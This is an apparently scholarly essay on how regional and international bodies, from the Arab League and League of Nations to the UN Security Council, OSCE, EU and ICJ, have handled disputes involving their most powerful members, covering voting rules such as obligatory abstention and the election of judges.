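The three American cases might only reflect the United States' exceptionally large lead over its neighbours, so the Arab League is a useful comparison. Egypt was the League's most populous member and its political centre in the 1950s and 1960s. The League had its headquarters in Cairo, and every secretary general until 1979 was Egyptian. Each member had one vote in the League's Council, but a decision bound only the states that had voted for it, so a majority could not bind Egypt against its will.

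In February 1958 Egypt and Syria merged to form the United Arab Republic, under the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. That May a revolt broke out in Lebanon against its pro-Western president, Camille Chamoun. Chamoun's government complained to the Arab League and the UN Security Council that Nasser was arming the rebels. The League's Council met in Libya and unanimously agreed on a draft in which it blamed nobody, offered to send a committee to Lebanon, and asked Lebanon to withdraw its complaint from the UN.

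Two days later, Pinfari recounts, the Lebanese delegation withdrew its support and the draft failed. Lebanon, the smaller state, had good reason to withdraw, because it would have given up its hearing in New York in return for a committee from an organisation in which the accused state had the most influence. The UN sent observers, and in July US Marines landed in Lebanon at Chamoun's request. In August the League's secretary general helped the Arab governments agree on a UN resolution in which they promised to stay out of one another's affairs. Pinfari credits the League with contributing to the settlement through this diplomacy, although its Council had failed.

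Syria left its union with Egypt in 1961. The Arab League's secretary general helped arrange the return of each side's soldiers, but in July 1962 Syria accused Egypt of interfering in its politics. The two governments asked for open sessions so that Arab journalists could follow them. The publicity made compromise harder, and the Egyptian delegation walked out and threatened to leave the League. The members adopted no finding, and the quarrel lasted until a coup in Syria in March 1963.

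Egypt was by then fighting in Yemen, where army officers had overthrown the monarchy in September 1962. It sent tens of thousands of soldiers to defend the new republic, while Saudi Arabia armed the royalists. The League took a year to adopt a resolution and send a fact-finding mission. Rivalries among the members kept them from giving the mission a stronger role, and two summits in 1964 did not settle the conflict. Fighting resumed that December, and the League did not intervene again. Hussein Hassouna, who wrote a history of the League's disputes, explained that talks between the governments concerned seemed more likely to succeed than another attempt by the League. Egypt agreed to leave only in August 1967, in a deal with Saudi Arabia, two months after losing the Six-Day War to Israel.

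Pinfari's list of conflicts includes seven inter-Arab disputes, all begun between 1958 and 1962, in which Egypt, or its union with Syria, was a party or backed one side. The Arab League tried to mediate in five of them, and he credits it with at least some success in four. That is better than its general record, but the evidence for crediting the League is weak. Egypt's 1958 border dispute with Sudan subsided because of a Sudanese election just after the League became involved. He notes that the governments in the Yemen conflict largely bypassed the League. The League's Council did not find against Egypt in any of the seven disputes.

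The Arab League punished Egypt once, after it signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979. Within days, Arab ministers met in Baghdad, suspended Egypt's membership and moved the League's headquarters to Tunis. Most Arab governments also broke off diplomatic relations. This is the clearest case of a regional organisation acting against its leading state, but the conditions were unusual. Egypt had broken with a position that nearly all the other members shared, and Iraq and Saudi Arabia had the money and ambition to lead without it. Members could also carry out the penalties themselves because they controlled their own embassies and aid. Egypt kept the treaty, and the League still readmitted it in 1989.

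International bodies can also have trouble keeping their procedures when the leading state is not the United States. In both organisations, how far the council went depended heavily on the unity of the other members. A realist would add that neither the 1979 suspension nor the 1989 vote made the leading state change course.

### How scholars scored success

Several scholars have compared results across many conflicts instead of relying on single cases. Joseph Nye, in *Peace in Parts* (1971), compared how the OAS, the Organization of African Unity (OAU) and the Arab League had handled nineteen conflicts between 1948 and 1970. In 1979 Mark Zacher examined 116 conflicts from around the world to see whether an organisation had managed to halt aggression. Their figures, as Pinfari reports them, differ even on which organisation did best.

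| Measure | OAS | OAU | Arab League |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nye: share of conflicts settled | 30% | 20% | 67% |
| Nye: score weighted by difficulty | 856 | 418 | 263 |
| Zacher: share of conflicts in which the body succeeded | 37% | 19% | 12% |

The Arab League comes first on Nye's simple count and last on his weighted score, which gives points for how complex and intense each dispute was. Its 67 per cent success rate comes from only three conflicts, so one different judgement would have moved it by 33 percentage points. Two of the three, Lebanon and Yemen, involved Egypt. Nye thought the League had helped in Lebanon but did not count Yemen as a success. For comparison, Zacher put the UN's success rate at 9 per cent.

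Later books and articles contain another figure, that the League succeeded in only six of 77 disputes. Pinfari traced it to a 1994 chapter by Ibrahim Awad, who did not list the cases or cite a source.

The largest of the older studies is Haas's *Regime decay* (1983). Haas started with 146 disputes from 1945 to 1970, which *Conflict Management by International Organizations, 1945-1970* (Haas, Butterworth and Nye, 1984) describes, and added later ones up to 1981. His main analysis covers up to 217 disputes, including some that nobody took to an international organisation. Governments referred 123 to the UN and 80 to regional bodies. Haas scored separately whether an organisation had helped to settle a dispute, keep other states out of it or stop the fighting, and he distinguished great from limited success. His overall success rate for the UN counts any dispute with at least some success.

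Haas, who was mainly interested in change over time, found that the system for managing conflicts had begun to decay around 1970, and he attributed this partly to the decline of American dominance. This suggests that the leading state, which is the hardest to judge, may also be the one whose support makes an organisation effective in everyone else's disputes.

He did not calculate a success rate for disputes in which a leading state was a party, but he lists eighteen intense conflicts that reached the UN and that it failed to manage. The United States or the Soviet Union had its own forces directly involved in five of them: Korea, Hungary, the Cuban missile crisis, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Most of the others concerned southern Africa, Portugal's colonies or civil wars, so a superpower was far from the only obstacle.

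The Suez war of 1956 is on his list of great successes. Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, had attacked Egypt together with Israel, but they withdrew after the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. Suez shows that an organisation can deal with a very powerful member when a stronger one opposes that member, but a complainant against the strongest member would not have that help.

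Pinfari compiled a longer list for the Arab League, with 56 conflicts from 1945 to 2008, and used a stricter test for mediation. The League had to take a political decision and then take recognisable action to carry it out. A debate or a resolution alone did not qualify, which excluded much of the League's activity, since its Council passed 993 resolutions in its first ten years. Pinfari called the League the primary cause of a settlement only if he could separate its effect from that of other mediators, coups and armies. Otherwise, he recorded a contribution.

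The League mediated in 19 conflicts, about a third of the total. It was the main cause of success in five and at least contributed to success in twelve. It mediated more often in small conflicts, stepping into 12 of the 20 that caused fewer than 1,000 deaths but only 7 of the 36 larger ones. Most of its successes involved sending a mission to the area, often led by the secretary general or a deputy.

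Pinfari lists thirteen conflicts for the Gulf Cooperation Council. The council intervened in seven and had some success in four, including a 1992 border dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, the council's leading state. But Qatar was boycotting the council's ministerial meetings at the time, and Pinfari found no proof that the meetings had any direct effect. Qatar's ruler travelled to Saudi Arabia that December after diplomacy by Egypt and others.

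The project Nathan summarised used case studies of eleven regional organisations rather than a success rate. It examined how much violence there was among and within the members, what each organisation did about it and how those efforts ended. The results varied over time as well as between organisations. Nathan does not treat disputes with a leading state separately, but one comparison is relevant to them. When Ethiopia, the most populous country in the Horn of Africa, went to war with Eritrea in 1998, the members of the local organisation lost interest in building joint peacemaking mechanisms. The OAU, which covered the whole continent, brokered the agreement that ended the war in 2000. A state much more powerful than its neighbours may be less dominant in a larger group, though one war is weak evidence for a general rule.

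These studies measured peace, not whether the strongest member had judged its own case, and a council can do well on one and badly on the other. The Dominican intervention would score fairly well on their tests because the OAS obtained a truce and helped to arrange a settlement. Panama would score close to zero because the OAS passed a resolution after the invasion and did nothing further. Yet the United States cast a deciding vote in the Dominican case, whereas the other members outvoted it over Panama.

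### Disputes that never reached a council

There are too few cases to calculate a reliable failure rate for leading states, and it would help to know how the same councils treat other states. The Arab League, for example, mediated in only five of 22 major civil wars. Pinfari thinks its members shared an interest in keeping outsiders away from their internal conflicts, whoever was involved. If the League usually stayed out, Egyptian power cannot fully explain its weak effort in Yemen.

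Missing cases distort the record in the other direction. Zacher noted that at least nine of his seventeen Arab conflicts never came before the League. Some were minor unrest, but a government that expects to lose, or fears what its powerful neighbour will do next, has good reason not to complain. Charters and procedures keep out other disputes, as in South Asia and the Gulf. Haas also left out 27 disputes that governments had referred, because he judged that the organisation could have done nothing short of enforcement or that the complaint was propaganda. His examples include incidents between American and Soviet aircraft. The exclusions make sense for a study of conflict management, but they remove some of the complaints that would show how organisations deal with their strongest members.

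The record could also understate the councils' influence, because when a government drops a plan that it expects to cause trouble with its partners, there is no dispute to count. More recent work addresses this by studying pairs of states instead of complaints. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, Russett, Oneal and Davis found that between 1950 and 1985 two states were less likely to have an armed dispute with each other if they belonged to more of the same international organisations, even after allowing for their relative power, trade and alliances. In 2004 Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom compared different kinds of organisation and found that the benefit came mainly from security bodies with well-developed institutions.

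These studies have far more data than the older ones, but they cannot settle the question either. States that get on well tend to join the same organisations, so some of the peace may have existed before they joined. An average across many pairs of countries is also weak evidence about the few pairs in which one state could easily overpower the other.

A complaint can also have an effect after the leading state has formally defeated it. In 1973 Panama persuaded the Security Council to meet in Panama City and proposed a resolution calling for a new treaty on the Panama Canal, which the United States controlled. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and Britain abstained, but the United States vetoed it. Four years later the United States signed treaties that gave Panama the canal from the end of 1999. Haas counted the dispute as a limited success for the UN. It is unclear how much the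 UN contributed, because American and Panamanian negotiators had been discussing the canal since the 1960s and many people in Washington had come to think the old arrangement was more trouble than it was worth. But even though the veto blocked the resolution, the vote showed how isolated the United States was on the issue.

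## Deciding who may vote

In 1973 the United States vetoed Panama's resolution on the Panama Canal, although it was a party to the dispute. It arguably had no right to vote, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement. Governments have written several such rules since 1919. All are meant to stop an accused state from blocking a decision alone, but they differ in how much power they leave to its allies.

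### Manchuria and the League's rule

The League Council normally decided by unanimity, which in effect gave every member a veto. Article 15 of the League's Covenant made an exception for serious disputes by leaving out the parties' votes. If the Council could not settle such a dispute, it could publish a report with recommendations. When every Council member except the parties agreed to the report, all League members had a duty not to go to war with a party that complied with it. Either party could also have the case moved to the Assembly, where all League members sat. A report there needed the agreement of every government on the Council and a majority of the others, again leaving out the parties. The judges in the Mosul case had drawn on this article.

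In September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The Japanese army used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. Japan was the strongest power in East Asia and had a permanent seat on the League Council. China complained under Article 11, which let the Council respond quickly to any threat of war but still counted the parties' votes. On 24 October the Council voted thirteen to one to ask Japan to withdraw its troops within about three weeks. Japan cast the one vote against, so the resolution had no legal force.

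China changed course in January 1932, after fighting had spread to Shanghai. It invoked Article 15 and then had the case moved to the Assembly. The members waited for the report of a commission that Japan itself had proposed, led by Britain's Lord Lytton. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted its own report, rejecting Japan's claim of self-defence and recommending self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. Forty-two states voted for it, Japan voted against and Siam abstained. The Assembly's president, Paul Hymans, declared the report unanimously adopted, because Japan's vote did not count and the rules treated an abstaining state as absent.

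Japan's delegates walked out, and a month later their government gave notice that it was leaving the League. No member imposed sanctions, and Japan held Manchuria until 1945. The voting rule had prevented a permanent Council member from blocking a reasoned finding against itself, as its drafters intended. But seventeen months had passed since the first complaint, and Japan had used them to set up a client state in Manchuria. Part of the delay came from starting under Article 11, which other governments preferred because they hoped civilian politicians in Tokyo would rein in the army.

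### The limit on the UN veto

The founders of the UN dropped the League's general unanimity rule and gave a veto only to the Security Council's five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and the United States. They did so because the League had struggled without the United States, and because no great power would send troops to enforce a decision it opposed. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, some smaller states still objected, especially to a veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts how Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

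The great powers had already accepted one limit on the veto. The United States and Britain had wanted a party to a dispute to lose its vote even when the Council was considering sanctions or force, while the Soviet Union opposed any such restriction. Their compromise became the last clause of Article 27(3), which requires that in decisions on peaceful settlement "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting".

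Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* lists four conditions that must all be met before a Council member has to abstain. The decision must be substantive, not procedural. It must fall under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, or Article 52(3), on settlement through regional organisations. There must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, on sanctions and force, so an accused permanent member may veto sanctions against itself, but not a recommendation that it negotiate.

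By Security Council Report's count, only six Council members have clearly obeyed the rule: France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Argentina. India and Pakistan were the most consistent, and each abstained from votes on their conflict during its term in the early 1950s. Argentina was the last to obey it, in June 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina.

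Britain and France gave up little by abstaining when they were parties to a dispute. In 1946 they abstained on proposals about their troops in Syria and Lebanon, and the Soviet Union then vetoed the main text because it found the wording too weak. In 1947 Britain blamed Albania for mines that had killed 44 British sailors in the Corfu Channel. Britain abstained as the complainant, and the Soviet Union protected Albania with a veto. Britain also abstained eleven times that year in votes on Egypt's demand that British troops leave, and none of the proposals had enough support to pass.

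The best example of restraint by an accused permanent member came in 1978. The United States had admitted Ian Smith, the leader of Rhodesia's white minority government, despite UN sanctions. It let the Council adopt a resolution criticising this and said it was abstaining "in the spirit of" Article 27(3). Chappell and Svoboda (2022), in *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?*, note that some scholars don't count the abstention as compliance, because the matter may not have been a dispute.

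### How Council members avoid the rule

There were violations as early as 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on Berlin. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France were all occupying the city, and all four voted. In 1983 the Soviet Union vetoed a call to investigate its shooting down of a Korean airliner. In 2009 Russia used its veto to end the UN observer mission in Georgia, a country it had fought the year before.

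The Charter gives members several ways to argue that the rule does not apply. One is to call the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute, and Chappell and Svoboda report that some states avoided the word "dispute" in the early years for this reason. In 1948, a committee of the UN General Assembly proposed that a dispute exists when one state accuses another of breaking its obligations or endangering peace, and the accused state contests the facts or what they imply. The ICJ put more weight on labels in 1971, when South Africa argued that some Council members should have abstained from votes on its control of Namibia. The judges replied that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a situation, and that South Africa had not asked it to treat the matter as a dispute.

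Members can also argue that a text belongs under Chapter VII. In 1982, Panama's delegate asked whether the parties to the dispute could vote on a resolution demanding that Argentina withdraw from the Falkland Islands. The British delegate replied that the resolution fell under Chapter VII, and the Council's president seems to have accepted this. The resolution passed with ten votes, one more than the nine it needed, so it would have passed without Britain's.

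Libya's case in 1992 was more awkward. Britain, France and the United States accused Libya of involvement in the bombing of two airliners, and Libya said that all three were parties to the dispute and must abstain. The Council's president that month, a British diplomat, made no formal ruling, and all three voted. Their votes did not decide the outcome, since the resolution passed unanimously, but a party had presided over a meeting in which its own right to vote was in question.

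In March 2014 Russia was about to annex Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, after a referendum it was organising there. The United States proposed a resolution that declared the referendum invalid and urged the parties to seek a "peaceful resolution of this dispute". *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) concludes that this wording placed the resolution under Chapter VI. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The resolution would have passed if Russia had abstained, but no Council member said that Russia should.

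Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well or may not have wanted to challenge Russia without wider support. The other permanent members had a reason to keep quiet, since they could face the same argument later. When Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, only Norway objected to Russia voting, and it did so after the vote, which was too late under the Council's practice. In 1976, when several members questioned a French veto over the island of Mayotte, which the Comoros claimed, the president told them that such a challenge must come before the vote.

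### The argument over reviving it

Most of the pressure to revive the rule comes from states outside the Council. In the Pact for the Future, a plan for reforming international cooperation adopted in September 2024, UN members called for full adherence to the Charter, including Article 27(3). According to Security Council Report, nine states without a Council seat raised the matter at a November 2025 debate on the Council's working methods, but no Council member did.

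France argued in the Mayotte case that the duty to abstain no longer bound anyone, because so many states had voted on their own disputes without reproach. Practice can change what a treaty means. For instance, the Charter seems to require every permanent member to vote in favour of a resolution, but the ICJ accepted in 1971 that a voluntary abstention does not block one, because members had long treated abstentions that way. UN members generally accepted that practice, whereas they have protested against parties voting on their own disputes. These protests have not made anyone follow the rule, but they make it hard to argue that members agreed to abolish it.

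A harder problem is who decides whether a dispute exists and who is a party to it. If the Council votes on that, the accused member can claim that the question is substantive and veto it. If the other members answer that the question is procedural, the accused member can try to veto that decision too. Diplomats call this the double veto. The Council's president could instead rule on the point, and under the Council's rules a ruling stands unless the members overturn it. Gladwyn Jebb of Britain, the Council's president in September 1950, defeated a double veto this way when Nationalist China, which then held the Chinese seat, tried to stop the Council from inviting a delegation from Beijing. Jebb ruled that the invitation was procedural, and his ruling stood.

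Nationalist China, however, was the weakest permanent member and had little support. A president who did the same to the United States or Russia would need at least nine members to treat a resolution as adopted over that state's negative vote. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that a party's vote was illegal in such a case and must not count. If the other permanent members agreed, they would set a precedent that could be used against them. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an opinion on the law, but the Council would still have to act on it.

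Supporters of the rule think it suits complaints about biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and its members take complaints to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It wanted the fifteen Council members to form a commission and investigate within four weeks. Russia and China voted for this, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Several of the ten said Russia had offered no credible evidence.

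Chapter VI gives the Council its power to investigate disputes, so Russia and the United States should probably both have abstained. China would then have cast the only vote in favour. The abstention rule would not have changed the result in this case, but it could in a case with better evidence, because an accused permanent member could not block an investigation alone. It could still veto any sanctions that followed.

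The Sudanese civil war raises the question of whether a state that backs one side is a party. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution, supported by the other fourteen Council members, that urged the Sudanese army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces to stop fighting. Bhattacharjee (2026) argues in *The Judge Who Armed the War* that Russia's involvement in the war made it a party, and that the draft fell under Chapter VI because it only urged and recommended. Russia also objected that the draft bypassed Sudan's government, an objection that would matter much less if the Council had been using its enforcement powers.

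That argument about Chapter VI is persuasive. How much support makes a state a party is a harder question, which Council members have discussed without settling. If supplying arms were enough, the United States would have to abstain on many resolutions about Israel, and other arms exporters would face similar challenges. A wide definition would remove more conflicts of interest but give the permanent members more reason to resist the rule. A definition limited to states that are directly accused would leave out most proxy wars but be easier to apply.

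### Consensus minus one

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, tried a different rule at the end of the Cold War. Its members included the United States, Canada and nearly every state in Europe. It decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision. In January 1992 its foreign ministers made an exception, which diplomats call consensus minus one, for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of members' commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In such cases the other members could act without the consent of the state concerned, but only through declarations and political steps outside its territory.

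They used it within months against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. In May 1992 the other members condemned its part in the war in Bosnia and took decisions on the crisis without its consent. In July they suspended it from meetings. Even Russia, which had more sympathy for Serbia than most, did not block this. Yugoslavia answered in 1993 by refusing to let the organisation's observers stay in Kosovo and two other regions unless it got its seat back. The observers left, and Yugoslavia did not return to the organisation until November 2000, after President Slobodan Milošević had lost power.

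The members have never used consensus minus one against Russia, although the annexation of Crimea and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine were far more serious than most violations the ministers could have had in mind. The main obstacle was Belarus, which let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory and could have blocked any decision by itself. Some governments also wanted to keep a place where they could talk to Moscow. In 2014 the members also needed Russia's consent to send monitors to Ukraine, which it gave in March.

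A version for two states has existed since December 1992, when the ministers gave themselves the power to send two members to conciliation without the consent of either. They have never used it, and it would not have solved the problem of Belarus because it allows only conciliation.

### France and Germany judge each other

In 2003 Germany and France, the two largest economies in the euro area, were both running budget deficits above the European Union's limit of 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the finance ministers to find that neither country had done enough to cut its deficit and to give each formal notice to do so. Countries that ignored the notice could be fined. France and Germany replied that their economies were barely growing and that sudden cuts would make things worse.

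Article 104(13) of the treaty required two-thirds of the ministers' weighted votes for these decisions, "excluding the votes of the representative of the Member State concerned". The exclusion referred to a single state, and the ministers took the two cases separately, so France and Germany could each vote on the other's deficit but not on its own.

Only the twelve euro members voted on the formal notices. They had 70 votes, but the state concerned could not vote on its own case, which left 60, ten of them held by the other accused state. The Commission needed 40 votes, and its opponents needed 21 to block it. On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed. The ministers then adopted conclusions that put the procedure on hold and relied on French and German promises to reduce the deficits. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the conclusions with a total of 20 votes,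 which left 40 out of 60 in each case, exactly two-thirds.

France and Germany did rescue each other, because if both had been unable to vote in either case, the conclusions would have had 30 votes out of 50, too few to pass. The Commission's own proposal might still have failed, since it would have needed 34 of those 50 votes and the four states that opposed the conclusions had only 20. The treaty's drafters had planned for one accused state at a time and had not considered two with the same interest.

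The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2004, in case C-27/04, the Court held that it could not review their failure to adopt the Commission's proposals, because ministers who do not reach a majority have not taken a decision. But it annulled the main parts of their conclusions, because the ministers had replaced the treaty's procedure with one of their own and had changed their earlier recommendations to France and Germany without a new proposal from the Commission. Neither state paid a fine, and in 2005 the governments loosened the deficit rules.

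In 2011 the EU changed its rules so that a fine the Commission recommends for a euro member takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection similarly goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under rules like these, an accused state needs a large majority on its side, rather than just enough allies to block action. A euro member can still lobby the Commission, however. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, answered "because it is France" when he was asked in 2016 why the country had received so much leeway on its budget.

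### One complaint under four rules

An example shows why allies matter. Suppose a council has fifteen members, five of them permanent, and a state outside the council accuses one of the permanent members. Twelve members want to send investigators, but the accused state and its two allies do not. Under both the veto and obligatory abstention, a resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Obligatory abstention takes away the accused state's vote, but an ally that is also a permanent member could still block the resolution.

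| Rule | Allies vote no; neither has a veto | Allies vote no; one has a veto | Allies abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Consensus minus one | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Veto | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Obligatory abstention | Passes, 12 to 2 | Fails | Passes, 12 to 0 |

Consensus minus one helps only when the accused state has no ally to block the decision, as was the case with Yugoslavia but not with Russia, which had Belarus. The League's Article 15 had the same weakness in the Council, because a single ally of a party could prevent the other members from reaching unanimity, though Japan had no such ally in 1933.

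A rule that parties to a dispute must abstain can keep their allies from blocking a resolution, unless one of those allies has a veto. The rule would have been enough in the 2014 vote on Crimea, when Russia cast the only veto and China abstained. It would have failed in 1989, when ten members supported a resolution against the US invasion of Panama. Britain and France voted against it alongside the United States, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Panama (1989)* (2024), and either could have blocked it alone.

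The accused state can also lobby the twelve members that want an investigation. Under obligatory abstention they have three votes more than they need, so blocking the investigation means persuading four of them to abstain. If the complainant sits on the council, it must abstain too, and the accused state needs to persuade only three. Leading states can offer aid, trade and security guarantees, which may make members easier to persuade.

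If the United States and China both had vetoes in a body overseeing AI, requiring parties to a dispute to abstain might work better than it has at the UN, since neither country would be likely to use its veto to protect the other. Giving their allies vetoes as well would remove much of that advantage.

### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto to discuss the matter, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. All 193 members have one vote each in the Assembly, and none has a veto. Liechtenstein led the effort to create the rule, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it. The vetoing state may speak first but does not have to explain its veto. When Security Council Report reviewed the practice in March 2026, every state that had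 cast a veto had chosen to speak.

The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025. They have given smaller states a regular chance to question permanent members in public, but there is little sign that they discourage vetoes. In 2024 permanent members blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986.

The Assembly can also recommend action. In 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Council decisions on the Korean War, the Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace. Under it, the Assembly can hold an emergency session within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can request the session, and no veto applies to the request. Recommendations need two-thirds of the votes, and the accused state may cast only one.

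The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) lists eleven emergency sessions. The first two took place in November 1956. In the first, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez war, the Assembly called for their withdrawal and created the first UN peacekeeping force, and American pressure helped get them out. In the second, the Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, where it was crushing an uprising, but the Soviet Union stayed because no stronger state could force it out.

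An emergency session is not always necessary, because the Assembly now meets throughout the year. In 2016, after repeated vetoes over Syria, it used its ordinary powers to create a body that collects evidence of war crimes there for future trials. In 2022 it recommended a register of the damage that Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. Neither body needed the consent of the state that had blocked the Security Council. But the Assembly can only recommend sanctions or the use of force, not order them.

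A veto in October 2026 showed how little time the Assembly may have. The UN had kept a mission in Western Sahara since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. Morocco controls most of the territory, while the Polisario Front wants a referendum with independence as an option. The mission's mandate was due to expire on 31 October, and the United States proposed a resolution that would make self-government within Morocco the only basis for talks. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, later said that the resolution would have extended the mission for a year, but Arab News' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* reported that it would have replaced the peacekeeping mission with a political one in April 2027.

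On 30 October the American draft received eleven votes, with three abstentions, and Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft that simply extended the mission for a year then received three votes in favour and eleven abstentions. The United States voted against it, but the draft would have failed anyway because it fell short of the nine votes needed. Russia's delegate called his vote against the American draft a "life-saving veto", according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*. The mission's mandate ran out the next day, and on 1 November the UN began winding it up.

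The Assembly met on 10 November. According to Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026), Russia's delegate said that the American text had sidelined the Polisario Front and that Western governments had wasted a chance to save the mission. The European Union blamed the veto for the mission's end. Observer's *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso* (2026) reported that fourteen more delegations spoke the next day, and that the meeting ended with speakers still waiting and no date set to resume. The debate met the ten-day deadline but began nine days after the mission had closed.

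Neither Russia nor the United States was a direct party to the Western Sahara dispute, so Article 27(3) would probably not have prevented this veto, even if the Council had followed it. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto*, published a week after the debate, urges the Assembly to preserve some of the mission's work under its own authority. The Assembly has created peacekeeping forces and civilian missions before. But it would need a two-thirds majority, and peacekeepers normally need the consent of the government that controls the territory. Morocco had welcomed the mission's end as a step towards closing the question at the UN.

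## Choosing the judges and keeping the court open

A leading state can influence who a court's judges are, even though it cannot vote on the judgment. At the ICJ, critics have mainly worried about biased judges, whereas the United States has kept the seats on the WTO's appeal court empty.

### How judges reach the World Court

The ICJ, often called the World Court, has fifteen judges, each from a different country. They serve nine-year terms, and five seats come up for election every three years. Small national groups of jurists nominate the candidates, which is meant to limit government influence. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, each group may name up to four people, no more than two of them of its own nationality. According to Oyarzabal (2024), in *Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice*, a government can still hold back a candidate it dislikes,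 because UN officials send the nomination invitations to foreign ministries and receive the names through each country's UN mission.

The General Assembly and the Security Council then vote separately, by secret ballot. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which is 97 votes in the Assembly and eight in the Council. No member has a veto, partly because Latin American governments opposed one in 1945. If the two bodies choose different people, they vote again. After three meetings, either can ask for a joint conference of six delegates to agree on a name. If the conference fails, the judges already elected choose someone to fill the seat. The UN has never needed this last step, but it prevents a state from keeping a seat empty by prolonging a deadlock.

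By custom, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council has a judge on the Court. For decades the only long gap was China's, from 1967 to 1985, which arose from the dispute over whether Taipei or Beijing represented China. By contrast, Oyarzabal counts 144 UN members that have never had a judge.

Britain lost its seat on the International Court of Justice in 2017, when its sitting judge, Christopher Greenwood, competed with India's Dalveer Bhandari for the last of five places. The United Nations' *Security Council, General Assembly Unable to Reach Agreement for Remaining Vacancy* records that the Council voted five times on 13 November and preferred Greenwood by nine votes to five each time. The Assembly kept choosing Bhandari, and a week later Britain withdrew Greenwood. In a letter quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly, Security Council Elect Judge to International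 Court of Justice*, Britain's ambassador said that more voting was unlikely to break the deadlock and mentioned his country's close relationship with India.

Russia's judge, Kirill Gevorgian, lost more heavily in November 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He received 77 of 192 votes in the Assembly. In the Council he never got more than six, while his Romanian rival, Bogdan Aurescu, got nine or ten in each round, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Five, four, three… and counting down?* infers from these numbers that the United States, Britain and France probably voted against Gevorgian, even though doing so weakened a custom that protects their own seats.

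Britain regained a seat on the court in November 2026. WAM's *UN elects five judges to International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that Dapo Akande of Britain and François Alabrune of France were among the winners, with terms starting in February 2027. Every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia will then have a judge on the court.

The losses show that the custom lasts only while other governments choose to follow it. But Britain lost to a rising power with wide support, and Russia was unusually isolated. In the same 2023 election, the American candidate, Sarah Cleveland, won 135 votes in the Assembly and at least twelve in every round in the Council. Nobody has yet tested whether UN members would reject a candidate from the United States or the People's Republic of China.

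### A judge for each side

A judge may sit in a case that involves his or her own country. A party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose a judge for that case, called a judge ad hoc, as Indonesia did when it chose Thomas Franck. The jurists who designed the system in 1920 thought governments would accept giving each side a national judge more readily than removing national judges. They also wanted someone on the bench who knew each party's law and could make sure the other judges understood that party's argument.

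These judges usually support the state they come from or that chose them. The best-known study, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005), examined more than a thousand individual votes in cases from 1946 to 2004. It recorded whether each judge sided with the applicant, the state that brought the case, or with the respondent, and used regressions to test whether the votes followed the judge's nationality and the similarities between the judge's country and the parties.

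One way to measure which party a judge's country more closely resembles is to compare the countries' scores on a trait such as democracy. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the judge's country scores 10, the applicant 9 and the respondent 2. The judge's country is 8 points from the respondent and 1 point from the applicant, so subtracting the second gap from the first gives 7. A positive number means that the judge's country is more like the applicant. If judges ignored such similarities, the number would not help to predict their votes.

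Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges voted for their own state, or the state that appointed them, about 90 per cent of the time, roughly 40 percentage points more often than judges with no such tie. When their own state was not involved, judges tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. There was weaker evidence that they favoured countries with a similar political system or culture, and no significant effect of region or NATO membership.

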